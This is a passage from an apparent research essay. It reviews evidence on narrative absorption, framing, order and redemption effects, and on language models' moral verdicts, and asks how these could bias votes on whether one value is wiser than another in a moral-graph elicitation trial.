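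Green and Brock then split the students at the median transportation score. The more absorbed half thought violence was more common than the less absorbed half did. They also leaned towards tighter restrictions on patients, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. They gave Katie an average of 48 out of 60 on scales such as good–bad and pleasant–unpleasant, compared with 43 from the less absorbed half. The newspaper and magazine labels made no reliable difference to absorption, beliefs or ratings of the sisters.

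These links with absorption are correlations. Perhaps people who already think the world is violent find a story about a murder more absorbing. Green and Brock tested this explanation on another 50 students, whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks before the reading. Earlier beliefs did not predict absorption, but absorption predicted changes in some beliefs. That makes the reverse explanation less likely. Another possibility is that some people respond more strongly to everything, including the story and the questionnaire.

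The second experiment, with 69 students, tried to vary absorption through reading instructions. One group had to imagine themselves as an actor playing Joan. Another only had to pay attention, because their answers would help the researchers evaluate the story for later studies. A third had to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grader. The average scores were 73.9, 70.7 and 65.0, a difference too uncertain to rely on in such a small sample. Several people in the third group said they had become caught up in the story and forgotten to look for difficult words.

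The same students then went back over the text and circled "false notes" (anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense). Green and Brock called these marks Pinocchios. The more absorbed half circled 4.1 passages on average and the less absorbed half 10.5. This is the paper's most direct evidence that absorbed readers are less critical, but it is another correlation. Absorption may keep readers from noticing false notes, or noticing them may prevent absorption. Only the belief measure about whether crime pays, one of four, differed reliably in this experiment.

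A third experiment, with 274 students, dropped the word-hunt task and added a label presenting the murder as a doctor's dream. Neither the labels nor the instruction to read like an actor changed absorption. The more absorbed half of the students again gave answers closer to the story, this time reliably on three of the four belief measures, and again rated the sisters more favourably. Male students read about a brother, John, in place of Joan. Across the three experiments combined, absorption was more clearly related to ratings of the characters than to any of the beliefs.

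### The experiment that changed absorption

Only the fourth experiment successfully manipulated transportation. In it, 99 students read no story, 36 read an irrelevant one, and about 165 read "Two Were Left", a three-page story about a boy and his dog stranded on an ice floe without food. The boy makes a knife and considers killing the dog, but can't do it and throws the knife away. The starving dog doesn't attack him either. A pilot sees the sun glinting on the knife and rescues them.

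Some students read normally and others hunted for difficult words. This time, everyone first had to confirm that they understood the task. The word hunt lowered average transportation from 63.8 to 59.0. It also lowered ratings of the boy and the dog, and agreement with the story's implied beliefs about loyalty and friendship. All the ratings below are on scales from 1 to 7, and the last column divides each gap by the typical spread of the answers.

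| What students rated | Word hunt | Normal reading | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beliefs about loyalty and friendship | 4.65 | 4.86 | 0.34 |
| The boy | 4.53 | 4.80 | 0.35 |
| The dog | 4.95 | 5.42 | 0.49 |
| The pilot | 4.62 | 4.77 | 0.17 |

The pilot's gap is small enough to be chance. The other gaps are evidence that changing how people read a story changes what they think afterwards, but hunting for words can also make people miss what happens. Students on the word hunt got slightly more memory questions wrong, an average of 0.51 against 0.11. When Green and Brock adjusted for those mistakes, the gap for the dog remained clear, but the gaps for the boy and the beliefs were no longer statistically significant. A second adjustment, for how many story events students mentioned, left the belief gap significant. Absorption is a reasonable explanation of the results,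 but poorer comprehension may account for some of them.

Students who read no story and those who read the irrelevant one did not differ reliably in these beliefs, and together they averaged 4.50. Students on the word hunt averaged 4.65, so distracted reading seems to have produced about two-fifths of the shift that normal reading did. This smaller shift was only marginally significant, but a story may have some effect even without full absorption.

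The fact-or-fiction labels again made no difference. Many students in the earlier experiments had misremembered the label, which could have explained the result, but nearly everyone in the fourth remembered it. With about eighty students under each label, a modest difference could still have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely. Telling voters that a transition story is invented might therefore do little to reduce its influence.

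### Why the meta-analyses seem to disagree

Several meta-analyses have since pooled hundreds of experiments on stories and persuasion. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found an average correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agree with it, across 37 comparisons and 7,376 people. Xu (2022) compared stories with statistical evidence across 65 pairs and 13,113 people. The average correlation was 0.016 in favour of stories, and the margin of error included zero.

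The two results are compatible because the studies used different comparison groups. Braddock and Dillard compared people who had encountered a story with people who hadn't received its message. Xu compared people who had encountered a story with people who had received another kind of message, such as statistics, which also change minds. Suppose a story moves beliefs by 0.35 standard deviations and a set of statistics moves them by 0.32. The story's effect is then 0.35 when compared with no message, but only 0.03 when compared with the statistics.

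To put the figures on one scale, a correlation $r$ between two equally large groups converts to a difference $d$ in standard deviations by

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

so that 0.17 becomes about 0.35 and 0.016 becomes about 0.03.

Other reviews show the same split. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 experiments on films, television, radio and podcasts, with 24,380 people. Most compared a story with either no message or an unrelated one, and 14 compared it with a non-narrative message of equivalent content. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) used 14 studies, nearly all on health, that compared a single story with a non-narrative message and questioned people both immediately and later. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and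 Li, 2015) covered 25 studies of health messages. The table gives the story's advantage in standard deviations, using the immediate results from Oschatz and Marker.

| Review | Comparison group received | Beliefs | Attitudes | Intentions | All outcomes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Braddock and Dillard | No story, or an unrelated message | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 | – |
| Rahmani and colleagues | No message, or an unrelated one | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
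| Rahmani and colleagues | An equivalent non-narrative message | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Oschatz and Marker | A non-narrative message | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Shen and colleagues | A non-narrative health message | – | – | – | 0.13 |
| Xu | Statistical evidence | – | – | – | 0.03 |

None of the figures in the third row differs reliably from zero, and the range for attitudes, −0.54 to 1.43, is too wide to support much of a conclusion. Oschatz and Marker's estimates are more precise. They show an advantage for stories on attitudes and intentions but none on beliefs.

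Whether stories or statistics persuade people more seems to depend on the outcome measured. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2014), a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. It suggests this is because beliefs and attitudes depend more on thinking, and intentions more on feeling. For environmental messages, *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories raised both people's sense of risk and their intention to act. The reviews agree that stories have no clear advantage in changing factual beliefs but disagree about attitudes, perhaps because a brochure or a list of reasons is a weaker rival than good statistics. A wisdom judgment evaluates someone, so it is more like an attitude than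 a belief about how often stabbings happen.

A rough calculation shows how these differences could change a vote. Assume that voters' opinions follow a bell curve, each voter answers "wiser" if their opinion is above a fixed point, and half would do so without the influence in question. A shift of 0.03 standard deviations raises the share to 51%, a shift of 0.17 raises it to 57%, and a shift of 0.35 raises it to 64%.

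The relevant figure depends on what replaces the story. If voters saw only the two values cards, they would lose the reasons for the change as well as the narrator, so the comparison would resemble the one with no message. If they read a plain paragraph giving the same reasons, they would lose only the narrative form. The second comparison measures bias better because the reasons stay fixed, and stories have a small advantage in it. The larger figures also include whatever people legitimately learn from a message.

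### Does absorption do the persuading?

If transportation were the main reason stories persuade, experiments that compared stories with other messages should show it. Oschatz and Marker tested this with the studies that had measured transportation. People who received a story were more transported, by a standardised coefficient of 0.21. More transported people were slightly more persuaded, with a coefficient of 0.05. The part of a story's advantage that passes through absorption is the product of the two:

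$$0.21 \times 0.05 \approx 0.01$$

The advantage that didn't pass through absorption was 0.13. The analysis had little statistical power, and short questionnaires may measure absorption poorly. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a story is harmless as long as nobody becomes absorbed in it. Other persuasive features of stories, such as a concrete example or a clear chain of cause and effect, could work on a reader who remains detached.

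### Stories that did not persuade

A story can also fail to persuade. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (Nera, Pantazi and Klein, 2018) tested the prediction that an episode of the television series *The X-Files* would make viewers more inclined to believe in conspiracies. In the episode, a global elite plots to take over the United States with alien technology. In the first study, 37 Belgians watched it before answering questions about conspiracies, and 41 answered before watching. Those who watched first agreed slightly less with the conspiracy beliefs, averaging 4.35 out of 7 compared with 4.83, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

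The second study had 166 participants in Britain, recruited through Prolific, which also supplied the voters in the Moral Graph Elicitation trial. They read a summary and watched the last eight minutes of the episode. The study found no difference in conspiracy beliefs in either direction. Across both studies, the data were 20 times more likely if the episode had no effect than if it increased conspiracy beliefs.

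Nera and colleagues think the plot may have been too implausible and too remote from viewers' lives, and that fiction may worsen the already bad reputation of conspiracy theories. They also suspect that sceptical viewers need good arguments, which the episode lacked. In their second study, viewers who found the story less plausible reported arguing against it much more (r = −0.67), which fits this account. They also describe an earlier experiment in which an episode of *Law and Order* increased support for the death penalty, but a film sympathetic to gay marriage did not increase support for it. People may have held firmer opinions on gay marriage because it was prominent in American politics at the time.

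A transition story has few of the features that may have made the *X-Files* episode unpersuasive. Its events are ordinary, the values on both cards are respectable, and GPT-4 is prompted to give reasons that make the change plausible. Voters may resist a story more when it concerns a firmly held belief, as the abortion stories must often have done.

The *X-Files* studies also found that people who already tended to believe in conspiracies enjoyed the episode more, because it seemed more plausible to them. Similarly, a voter in a wisdom vote who already prefers curiosity to discipline may find the tired narrator convincing because of that preference. The story would then appear to have influenced the vote even though it had changed nothing.

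A single success or failure is hard to interpret because many experiments are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.35 standard deviations, researchers need about 130 people in each group. For a difference of 0.14, they need about 800. Green and Brock's second experiment had fewer than 30 students under each reading instruction. *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (Sun, Li and Wang, 2025) reviews 17 meta-analyses published between 1997 and 2023 and examines the individual results behind the averages, to see how the effects are distributed and how much statistical power the experiments had. An average can combine stories that persuade strongly with others that do nothing. Braddock and Dillard found signs of such variation that they couldn't explain by whether the story was in print or on film. For a moral graph, this variation matters more than the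 average because each edge depends on one particular story.

### A hundred words and a paid voter

The story about discipline and astronomy is about 110 words long. The shortest story in Green and Brock's experiments filled three pages, and even that was much less absorbing than the murder story. Green and Appel count the brief personal testimonials common in health research as stories, so very short texts can qualify. But a voter has little time to picture the narrator in 110 words, and little suspense to hold their attention, because the two values cards beside the story show where the narrator starts and finishes. Choi and colleagues found that longer environmental messages influenced behavioural outcomes more than shorter ones, which also suggests that a hundred words would influence readers less than several pages.

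It is less clear whether written stories generally have weaker effects than audio or video ones. Shen and colleagues found a significant effect for audio and video stories about health, but no significant effect for printed ones. In Oschatz and Marker's immediate results, stories had a larger advantage in print than in audio or video, but the difference was not reliable.

Voters also have to judge whether the narrator became wiser, and a task can interfere with absorption. The word hunt in Green and Brock's fourth experiment drew readers' attention away from the events, whereas the voters' task keeps it there. Their task might make them more critical, or it might just make them attend more closely to a one-sided account. Expecting to evaluate a story doesn't in itself prevent absorption. In Green and Brock's third experiment, students told to read attentively to help evaluate the story for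 future research were about as transported as those who imagined themselves in it.

Absorption among voters is therefore probably weak, and any change it makes to their general beliefs is probably small. Rahmani and colleagues add that experiments offer few examples of stories changing people's broad values. Attitudes tend to move only on the particular issues that a story deals with. This isn't reassuring, because the trial doesn't measure whether voters adopted the narrator's values. To help create an edge, voters only have to decide that one invented person became wiser. They decide within moments of reading, and their own values don't have to change.

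The ratings of protagonists are the most relevant part of Green and Brock's work. Readers of "Murder at the Mall" had to apply a conclusion from the story to the real world before it could affect their answers about psychiatric patients. They could think well of Katie without doing this, just as readers can think well of the narrator who discovered astronomy. In the fourth experiment, students who read normally rated the boy and the dog higher than students who read the same story while distracted. The distracted students may have missed some of the reasons to admire the characters, but the story gave both groups the same reasons.

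Green and Brock's students rated how good, pleasant and attractive the characters were, but not how wise they were. A favourable impression might spread from one quality to another, like the halo effect that Rudnev and colleagues suspected in their ratings of wise people. But the trial's question is also about change, and liking alone gives a voter no reason to answer "wiser" if they like the narrator equally before and after the change.

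Readers of a first-person story are unlikely to like the narrator's earlier and later selves equally. The later self tells the story, and the earlier self appears only in that telling. Readers who warm to the narrator are therefore warming to someone who already holds the new value and has a low opinion of life under the old one. How much this adds to the "wiser" vote is unknown, because nobody has varied voters' absorption or their liking for the narrator while keeping the two values and the reasons the same.

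## Framing and order: same values, different presentation

A transition story can sway even a completely detached voter through how it describes the two values and which one it mentions first. Psychologists call a change in judgment a framing effect when it comes from describing the same thing differently, and an order effect when it comes from which item people see first. Researchers have studied both for decades, often with dilemmas about who should live and who should die, but nobody seems to have measured either in votes on which values are wiser.

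### When two descriptions are the same

The best-known framing effect comes from the "Asian disease" problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and there are two possible programmes. The first saves 200 people for certain. The second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People tend to choose the first. But when the programmes are described by how many people die, so that 400 die under the first, people tend to choose the second. The two descriptions are equivalent, because if 200 of the 600 are saved, the other 400 die.

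Each of these two descriptions implies the other. Other framings stress different aspects of a situation. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, describe a man on a pier who sees a shark heading for five swimmers. He can make a noise to draw the shark away, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. All participants read about both outcomes, though the final question mentioned only the five swimmers being saved or only the fisherman being killed. This wording affected how strongly laypeople agreed that the man should make the noise.

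The emphasis in a question can carry information. A reader of Horvath and Wiegmann's summary suggested that people may infer an intention to kill from a question about killing, and may reasonably count that intention against the action. The researchers replied that nothing in the case suggests such an intention, but accepted that people might be applying a generally useful rule of thumb where it doesn't apply.

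A transition story frames values mostly by emphasis, and does so more strongly than the shark question. The shark question states both outcomes, whereas the story about discipline and astronomy omits whatever the narrator achieved through discipline. Readers can't tell from the exhausted narrator's account what a well-rested one would have written. Single phrases are easier to test for bias because a writer can change them without changing the reasons. For example, "stuck to routines" and "kept to routines" describe the same behaviour, but only the first sounds like a complaint.

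### Left, first and earlier

A transition story also mixes up three kinds of order: which values card is on the left of the screen, which value the text mentions first, and which value the character lived by first. In the astronomy story, discipline comes first in the text because it came first in the narrator's life. If the discipline card were also on the left, all three orders would match.

Only the order in the character's life is part of the change that voters are judging. The other two can vary without affecting it. Swapping the cards is easy, and a writer can change the reading order by starting at the end: "I follow my curiosity now, and can read about astronomy for hours. I used to think that discipline was the key to success." This narrator has made the same change as the original one, so if the rewrite alters the vote, the reading order has biased it. A narrator who gives up curiosity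 for discipline has made a different change, and voters may have good reason to answer differently. (They may also favour whichever value comes later in a life, which is a separate problem.)

The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood give an example of order that counts as evidence. You would infer something different about a person who smiled and then frowned than about one who frowned and then smiled. The order in which someone holds two values is also evidence, but the position of the cards on a screen is not.

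In *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011) distinguish order within a case, such as whether people read about an action's harms before its benefits, from order between cases, where judging one case affects the judgment of the next. The order in which a transition story presents its values is order within a case. Wiegmann and colleagues mention research on legal decisions and on children's moral reasoning in which either the earliest or the latest information counted for more, so this research doesn't predict whether a value would gain from being read about first. There is much more evidence on order between cases, which is relevant because each participant in the Moral Graph Elicitation trial voted on three stories.

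### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Much of that evidence uses the trolley problem. In the Switch version, someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead of five. In Push, someone saves the five by shoving a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. People usually judge Push more harshly.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether the order of cases affects professional philosophers' moral judgments less than other people's. They gave pairs of cases to philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities, and varied which case came first. Some pairs were trolley cases. Others were about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits either a tree or a girl, or about acting and failing to act, such as snatching a drowning person's life vest or not offering one. The table gives the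 share of each group that rated Push and Switch as equally good or bad.

| Group | Saw Switch first | Saw Push first |
|---|---:|---:|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD who specialised or were competent in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The last row covers 91 people. The effect looks larger for philosophers, but the differences between groups are small enough to be chance.

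Order also affected which principles the philosophers endorsed. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect, which would justify judging Push more harshly than Switch. Later in the questionnaire, 62% of the philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. Even the order of the moral-luck cases, which are unrelated to the doctrine, affected how many philosophers endorsed it.

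*Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested whether reflection would reduce bias in 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond if the case were different or described differently. They also had to wait 15 seconds after reading before the question appeared. These measures doubled the median time spent on the first trolley case, from 49 to 98 seconds.

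The extra time didn't reduce the order effect. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed Push or a similar case with a trapdoor, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The rating of Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases in their pair equally when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second.

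The same participants answered versions of the disease problem. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the wording was about people saved, and 79% chose it when the wording was about people dying. Among the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. Neither the delay nor familiarity with framing effects reduced the difference, and philosophers who considered themselves experts on the subject were no less affected.

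The psychologist David Mandel has questioned whether the disease problem reveals a mistake. People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". In that case, the safe programme really does sound better under the first wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then matter just as much in the second problem people see, but it mattered less. If Mandel were right, they would also expect a smaller effect among experts, who know the numbers are meant to be exact.

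These results suggest that recruiting thoughtful people and asking them to take their time is unlikely to prevent bias in wisdom votes. They don't show how large any order effect in the votes would be, because judging whether somebody has grown wiser is very different from judging a killing. If the effect were as large as the one for Switch, and voters' opinions followed a bell curve, it would move an evenly split vote to about 73% on one side. The harm would depend on how the stories were ordered. A story that always followed the same harsh example would consistently lose votes, while one that appeared in varied positions would mostly gain some votes and lose others. Those gains and losses matter more when an edge has at most about fifteen voters.

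### Is it a mistake to be affected by order?

People can have good reasons to judge a case differently after seeing another one. The standard of comparison is Bayes' rule, which also determines how far a majority vote should raise the odds that a move is a gain. A rational person multiplies the starting odds by one factor for each independent piece of evidence. Since multiplication gives the same result in any order, the order of the evidence makes no difference once the person has seen all of it. Someone who has seen only the first piece may reasonably disagree with someone who has seen only the second.

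Horne and Livengood use this point to criticize the research on philosophers. They call a change in judgment that occurs while people are still seeing the cases an "updating effect" and reserve the term "genuine ordering effect" for a difference that remains after people have seen them all. Most of the studies ask for a judgment after each case, so their participants may simply have been learning. Horne and Livengood also note that perception is subject to order effects, yet nobody concludes that we should stop trusting it.

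Schwitzgebel has answered that professional philosophers are unlikely to learn anything important from a minute with a famous puzzle. He accepts that the existence of some order effects proves little, and says their size and frequency are what matter. He also points out that the question about double effect came after all the cases, so the 2012 result meets the stricter definition. But that result did not replicate in the later study, where 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that design changes, such as adding disease problems and dropping the moral-luck cases, may be responsible.

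Rini makes a different criticism in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, observing that the philosophers have taught and argued about these cases for years. When a survey presents the trolley problem again, they should just report their usual answer, and the order of the questions shouldn't matter even if bias influenced that answer long ago. Since order did matter, Rini thinks the surveys may not have tested what they were meant to test. Perhaps many of the participants had never settled on an answer, or their answers kept changing. Philosophers are supposed to build theories on confident, stable judgments, so evidence about passing reactions would threaten their work less.

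The 2015 study addressed this objection by asking philosophers whether their opinion had been stable beforehand. For the trolley problem and double effect, 40% said it had, and the order of presentation affected them as much as it affected the others. Rini was not fully convinced, because without more context few professionals want to describe their own views as unstable.

This dispute is about philosophy as a profession, and most of it doesn't apply to a crowd of voters, who don't know the narrator and have no settled answer. The distinction between learning and bias still applies. A voter who notices that the first narrator gave up nothing of value may look for the same omission in the second story, which would make them a better judge. Changing the order within a single story is a stricter test of bias, because everyone has read the whole story before voting.

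Later work suggests that expertise may protect against some framing effects. Horvath and Wiegmann tested five of these effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Across all five scenarios, framing influenced both groups, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. When each scenario was analyzed separately, framing clearly affected the philosophers only on the disease-style problem, while it affected laypeople on both that problem and the shark question. Horvath and Wiegmann did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the philosophers' advantage on the shark question is tentative. They add that nobody could have predicted without testing which effects the philosophers would resist.

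### Why the harsher case wins

In the trolley studies, people usually judge Switch more harshly after Push, but judge Push much the same after Switch. Wiegmann and colleagues found this pattern in several earlier experiments and then tried to strengthen it. They gave 50 people in Göttingen a series of five cases, each slightly different from the one before, beginning with either Push or Switch. Seventeen of the 25 people who began with Switch agreed with diverting the train, while seventeen of the 25 who reached it last disagreed. Both groups gave Push an average rating of 2.16 out of 6.

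One possible explanation is that people feel they need a reason to forbid something but not to allow it. Someone who rejects Push may settle on a rule such as "you must not kill an innocent person" and then find that it also rules out Switch. Another possible explanation is that Push provokes a strong emotion, which lingers. Wiegmann and the psychologist Michael Waldmann propose a third, based on which causal path people attend to. In Push, the only path from the action to the rescue of the five runs through the hiker's death. In Switch, the rescue and the death are on separate paths, and people normally attend to the rescue. People who judge Push first are already looking for a path that leads to a death, and they can find one in Switch. People who start with Switch are looking for a path to the rescue that avoids the death, and Push has none.

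Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, tested the emotional explanation by replacing the people with teacups. In one case, a toy train will smash five cups unless someone diverts it towards a single cup. In the other, the only way to save the five is to throw a cup at a toy truck. The researchers asked 311 people whether one cup should be broken to save five. Order still mattered, which is hard to explain by strong emotion, but now it had an effect in both directions. Diverting the train seemed 0.45 standard deviations less acceptable after the throwing case, and throwing a cup seemed 0.27 standard deviations more acceptable after the train case. When 333 other people judged whether the same actions broke a household rule, order made no detectable difference. Mihailov and colleagues favour the causal explanation overall but say they can't yet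 explain the two-way effect.

Stories about discipline and curiosity are more like the teacup cases than the killing cases, so a lenient first judgment might carry over to the next story as easily as a harsh one. Wiegmann and colleagues think people transfer judgments most readily between similar cases, which is a reason to expect some carry-over in the trial, where all three of a participant's stories were chosen for being close to the participant's own value.

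Order within one story could also matter simply because voters give more weight to the latest point or to the earliest. Suppose a voter's opinion of the change starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new point, where a point in favour counts as +1 and a point against as −1. If the point in favour comes first, the opinion goes to +0.5 and then to −0.25. If it comes last, the opinion goes to −0.5 and then to +0.25. The same two points leave the voter on opposite sides because the later one has more weight. If the voter's attention fades and they move only a tenth of the way towards the second point, the earlier one has more weight, and the opinion ends at +0.35 when the point in favour comes first and −0.35 when it comes last.

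Both imaginary voters break Bayes' rule. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, notes that experiments on how people revise their beliefs have mostly tested whether order matters, and adds a test of whether a person's latest opinion sums up everything relevant in the earlier evidence. Researchers could run either test with wisdom votes, but for the second they would also need to ask voters for an opinion partway through the story.

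### Who tells the story

The astronomy story is in the first person. It could also be told in the third person, about somebody called Sam, which would make the choice of narrator a framing variable too. But the change can alter what readers learn. In the first person, the claim that curiosity is "more sustainable" is one person's opinion of their own life, while from an outside narrator it sounds like a fact about Sam, unless the text adds that this is how Sam feels.

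The human evidence on point of view is thin, and it comes from people imagining themselves in a case, which is not the same as hearing a stranger tell a story in the first person. Rini describes a study in which laypeople were less willing to permit flipping the switch in the trolley case when they imagined doing it themselves than when they imagined somebody else doing it. A later study found the opposite difference among philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann's larger experiment found no such effect in either group, and they think there probably isn't one.

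In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in several ways while keeping the conflict the same. Four other models then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the conflict.

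Small surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is about the rate expected by chance, because the models' verdicts changed in 4% to 13% of cases when they judged an unaltered post again. Changing the point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts.

That figure combines two rewrites, and only one of them changes who tells the story. Retelling the quarrel in the third person, with the poster as "the main person", changed 27.3% of verdicts. The other rewrite kept the original first person but removed the forum's vocabulary and ended with "Am I at fault?", and it changed 21.3%. Much of the effect may therefore come from removing the signs that the text is a forum post, with the change of narrator adding perhaps 6 percentage points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also describe evaluation instructions tailored to each format, although elsewhere they call the instructions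 identical. If the instructions did vary, they could also account for some of the changed verdicts. The researchers acknowledge that even a careful rewrite can change how much control a person seems to have or how distant they feel.

The narrator's remarks about their own conduct had a smaller effect, and sometimes an unexpected one. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Across all the posts, self-justification slightly increased the blame on the narrator. The narrator of a transition story criticises their earlier self and approves of their present one, so it is hard to predict how a model would respond.

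### Models as voters

Language models could cast wisdom votes for a fraction of what people cost. The Reddit results suggest caution, though assigning blame in a quarrel is a different task. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row on 96.1% of the unaltered posts, yet 17.2% of its verdicts changed when the point of view changed. Repeated votes from such a model on one story could be nearly unanimous, but that agreement could disappear when someone else tells the story.

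How the researchers asked for a verdict mattered about as much. On unaltered posts, asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of the answers. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers normally put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. When the models received only a dilemma and no request for a verdict, they blamed the narrator in 9.2% of replies, compared with 38.2% under the standard instructions. Models built to reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts, much as a forced delay did not make the philosophers' judgments more stable.

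The experiment had no human participants judging the same rewrites, so it doesn't show that people would vote more consistently than the models. The four models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently. But a newer model would still need to be tested on transition stories, with the narrator and instructions varied, before its votes could stand in for a crowd's.

The model that wrote the stories would also matter. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept Gemini 2.5 Flash off their panel of judges because models may favour text they wrote. A moral graph whose stories and votes came from the same model would lack this safeguard.

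## Direction: why the later value looks like an improvement

Even if the astronomy narrator told the ending first, they would still have left discipline for curiosity and still be glad they did. If voters favour curiosity partly because the narrator ended up there, changing the reading order won't remove that advantage. This tendency to favour the later value is a direction effect.

To separate the pull from people's opinions of the two values, we would need votes on a move in each direction. Let $\theta$ be the share of voters who would call B wiser than A if the story exerted no pull, and suppose that everyone else would choose A. Suppose also that the pull adds the same share of "wiser" votes, $d$, to either story. Then

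$$s(A \to B) = \theta + d, \qquad s(B \to A) = (1 - \theta) + d$$

and adding the two gives

$$d = \frac{s(A \to B) + s(B \to A) - 1}{2}$$

If 75% of voters say that someone who moved from A to B became wiser, and 55% say the same of someone who moved from B to A, the pull toward the later value is 15 percentage points and the real majority for B is 60%. As with the opposite converts, a voter can consistently answer "wiser" both times, so this calculation can overstate the pull. It can also understate it, because voters who see no gain in either direction lower the sum of the two percentages.

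Nobody seems to have collected wisdom votes on such pairs, but psychologists and survey researchers have studied several habits of judgment that could produce a direction effect. Some would favour any later value, and others only one that the reader already likes.

### The taste for redemption

The astronomy story goes from exhaustion to hours of happy reading. Psychologists who study how people narrate their lives call this pattern, in which something bad leads to something good, redemption. In *A Comparison of Turning-Point Memories Among US and UK Emerging Adults*, Mansfield, Carrington and Shaw (2025) score it from −2 to +2 by comparing how a story begins with how it ends. A negative score means contamination, in which something good turns bad. They also list six forms of redemption from earlier research. Two of these, the moves from ignorance to knowledge and from immaturity to maturity,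 are close to definitions of growing wiser.

In *Redemptive Stories and Those Who Tell Them are Preferred in the U.S.*, McLean, Delker and colleagues (2020) had 1,872 American adults rate accounts of six traumatic events. Participants preferred redemptive accounts, which ended in growth, to those that ended badly. They also found the redemptive narrators more likable and credited them with better personality traits.

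A companion paper, *Who has to tell their trauma story* (Delker, Salton and colleagues, 2020), describes the materials, which closely resemble transition stories. They were first-person accounts of about 120 words in simple, conversational English. Two concerned sexual violence, and the other four concerned a car accident, a hurricane, a childhood illness and the sudden death of a friend. Only the last few sentences of each account varied. In them, the narrator was still suffering, had grown from the experience, or had grown and now devoted themselves to helping other victims. In one of the two studies, each participant read all six accounts with the same type of ending and then rated statements such as "I would like to be friends with this author" from 1 to 5. Roughly 230 people read each type.

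| Ending | Narrators of sexual violence stories | Narrators of other trauma stories |
|---|---:|---:|
| Still suffering | 2.82 | 2.92 |
| Personal growth | 3.33 | 3.53 |
| Growth and service to others | 3.36 | 3.55 |

For the four less stigmatised events, ending a very short story with a few sentences about growth raised the narrator's likability by 0.61 points, or about 1.4 standard deviations. Stories' effects on beliefs and attitudes are far smaller, averaging around a third of a standard deviation. Each person's score is an average over several stories, which narrows the spread and makes the gap look larger in standard deviations, but such an ending clearly can change what readers think of the narrator.

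It is less clear that the direction of the story was responsible. The growth ending contains good news that the other ending lacks, and people may prefer the company of someone who has recovered. The narrators who were still suffering hadn't gone from good to bad, so a closer test of direction would use the same good and bad periods in both stories and reverse their order. Participants rated the narrators' likability and personality, not their wisdom.

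McLean and colleagues ruled out two explanations for the preference for redemptive stories. Participants did not consider these stories more common than the others, so familiarity alone did not explain the preference. It also did not depend on how strongly participants believed that the world gives people what they deserve.

### Redemption outside the United States

The trial's voters were all Americans, so these are the relevant results for its moral graph. Anyone repeating the trial elsewhere would want to know whether the preference for redemption stories is particularly American. Researchers have some evidence about how people in other countries tell stories, but much less about how they judge the stories they read.

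*Narrative Identity in Context* collected accounts of low points and challenges from 438 adults in the United States, Japan, Israel and Denmark. The amount of redemption was among the features that differed most between countries. Mansfield and colleagues add that some accounts described accepting hardship rather than being transformed. They also describe British research in which people narrated a national tragedy from a victim's point of view. Those narrators were as likely to describe recuperation (carrying on with lasting scars) as growth.

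A comparison of American and British students found less of a difference. The students wrote about a turning point in their lives, and 71 of the 107 at an American university (66%) told a redemptive story, compared with 15 of the 25 at a British one (60%). The British group was so small that the comparison could have missed a sizeable difference, and about a quarter of that group were citizens of other countries. Mansfield and colleagues suggest that people may tell their own memories as redemptive stories more readily than an imagined stranger's.

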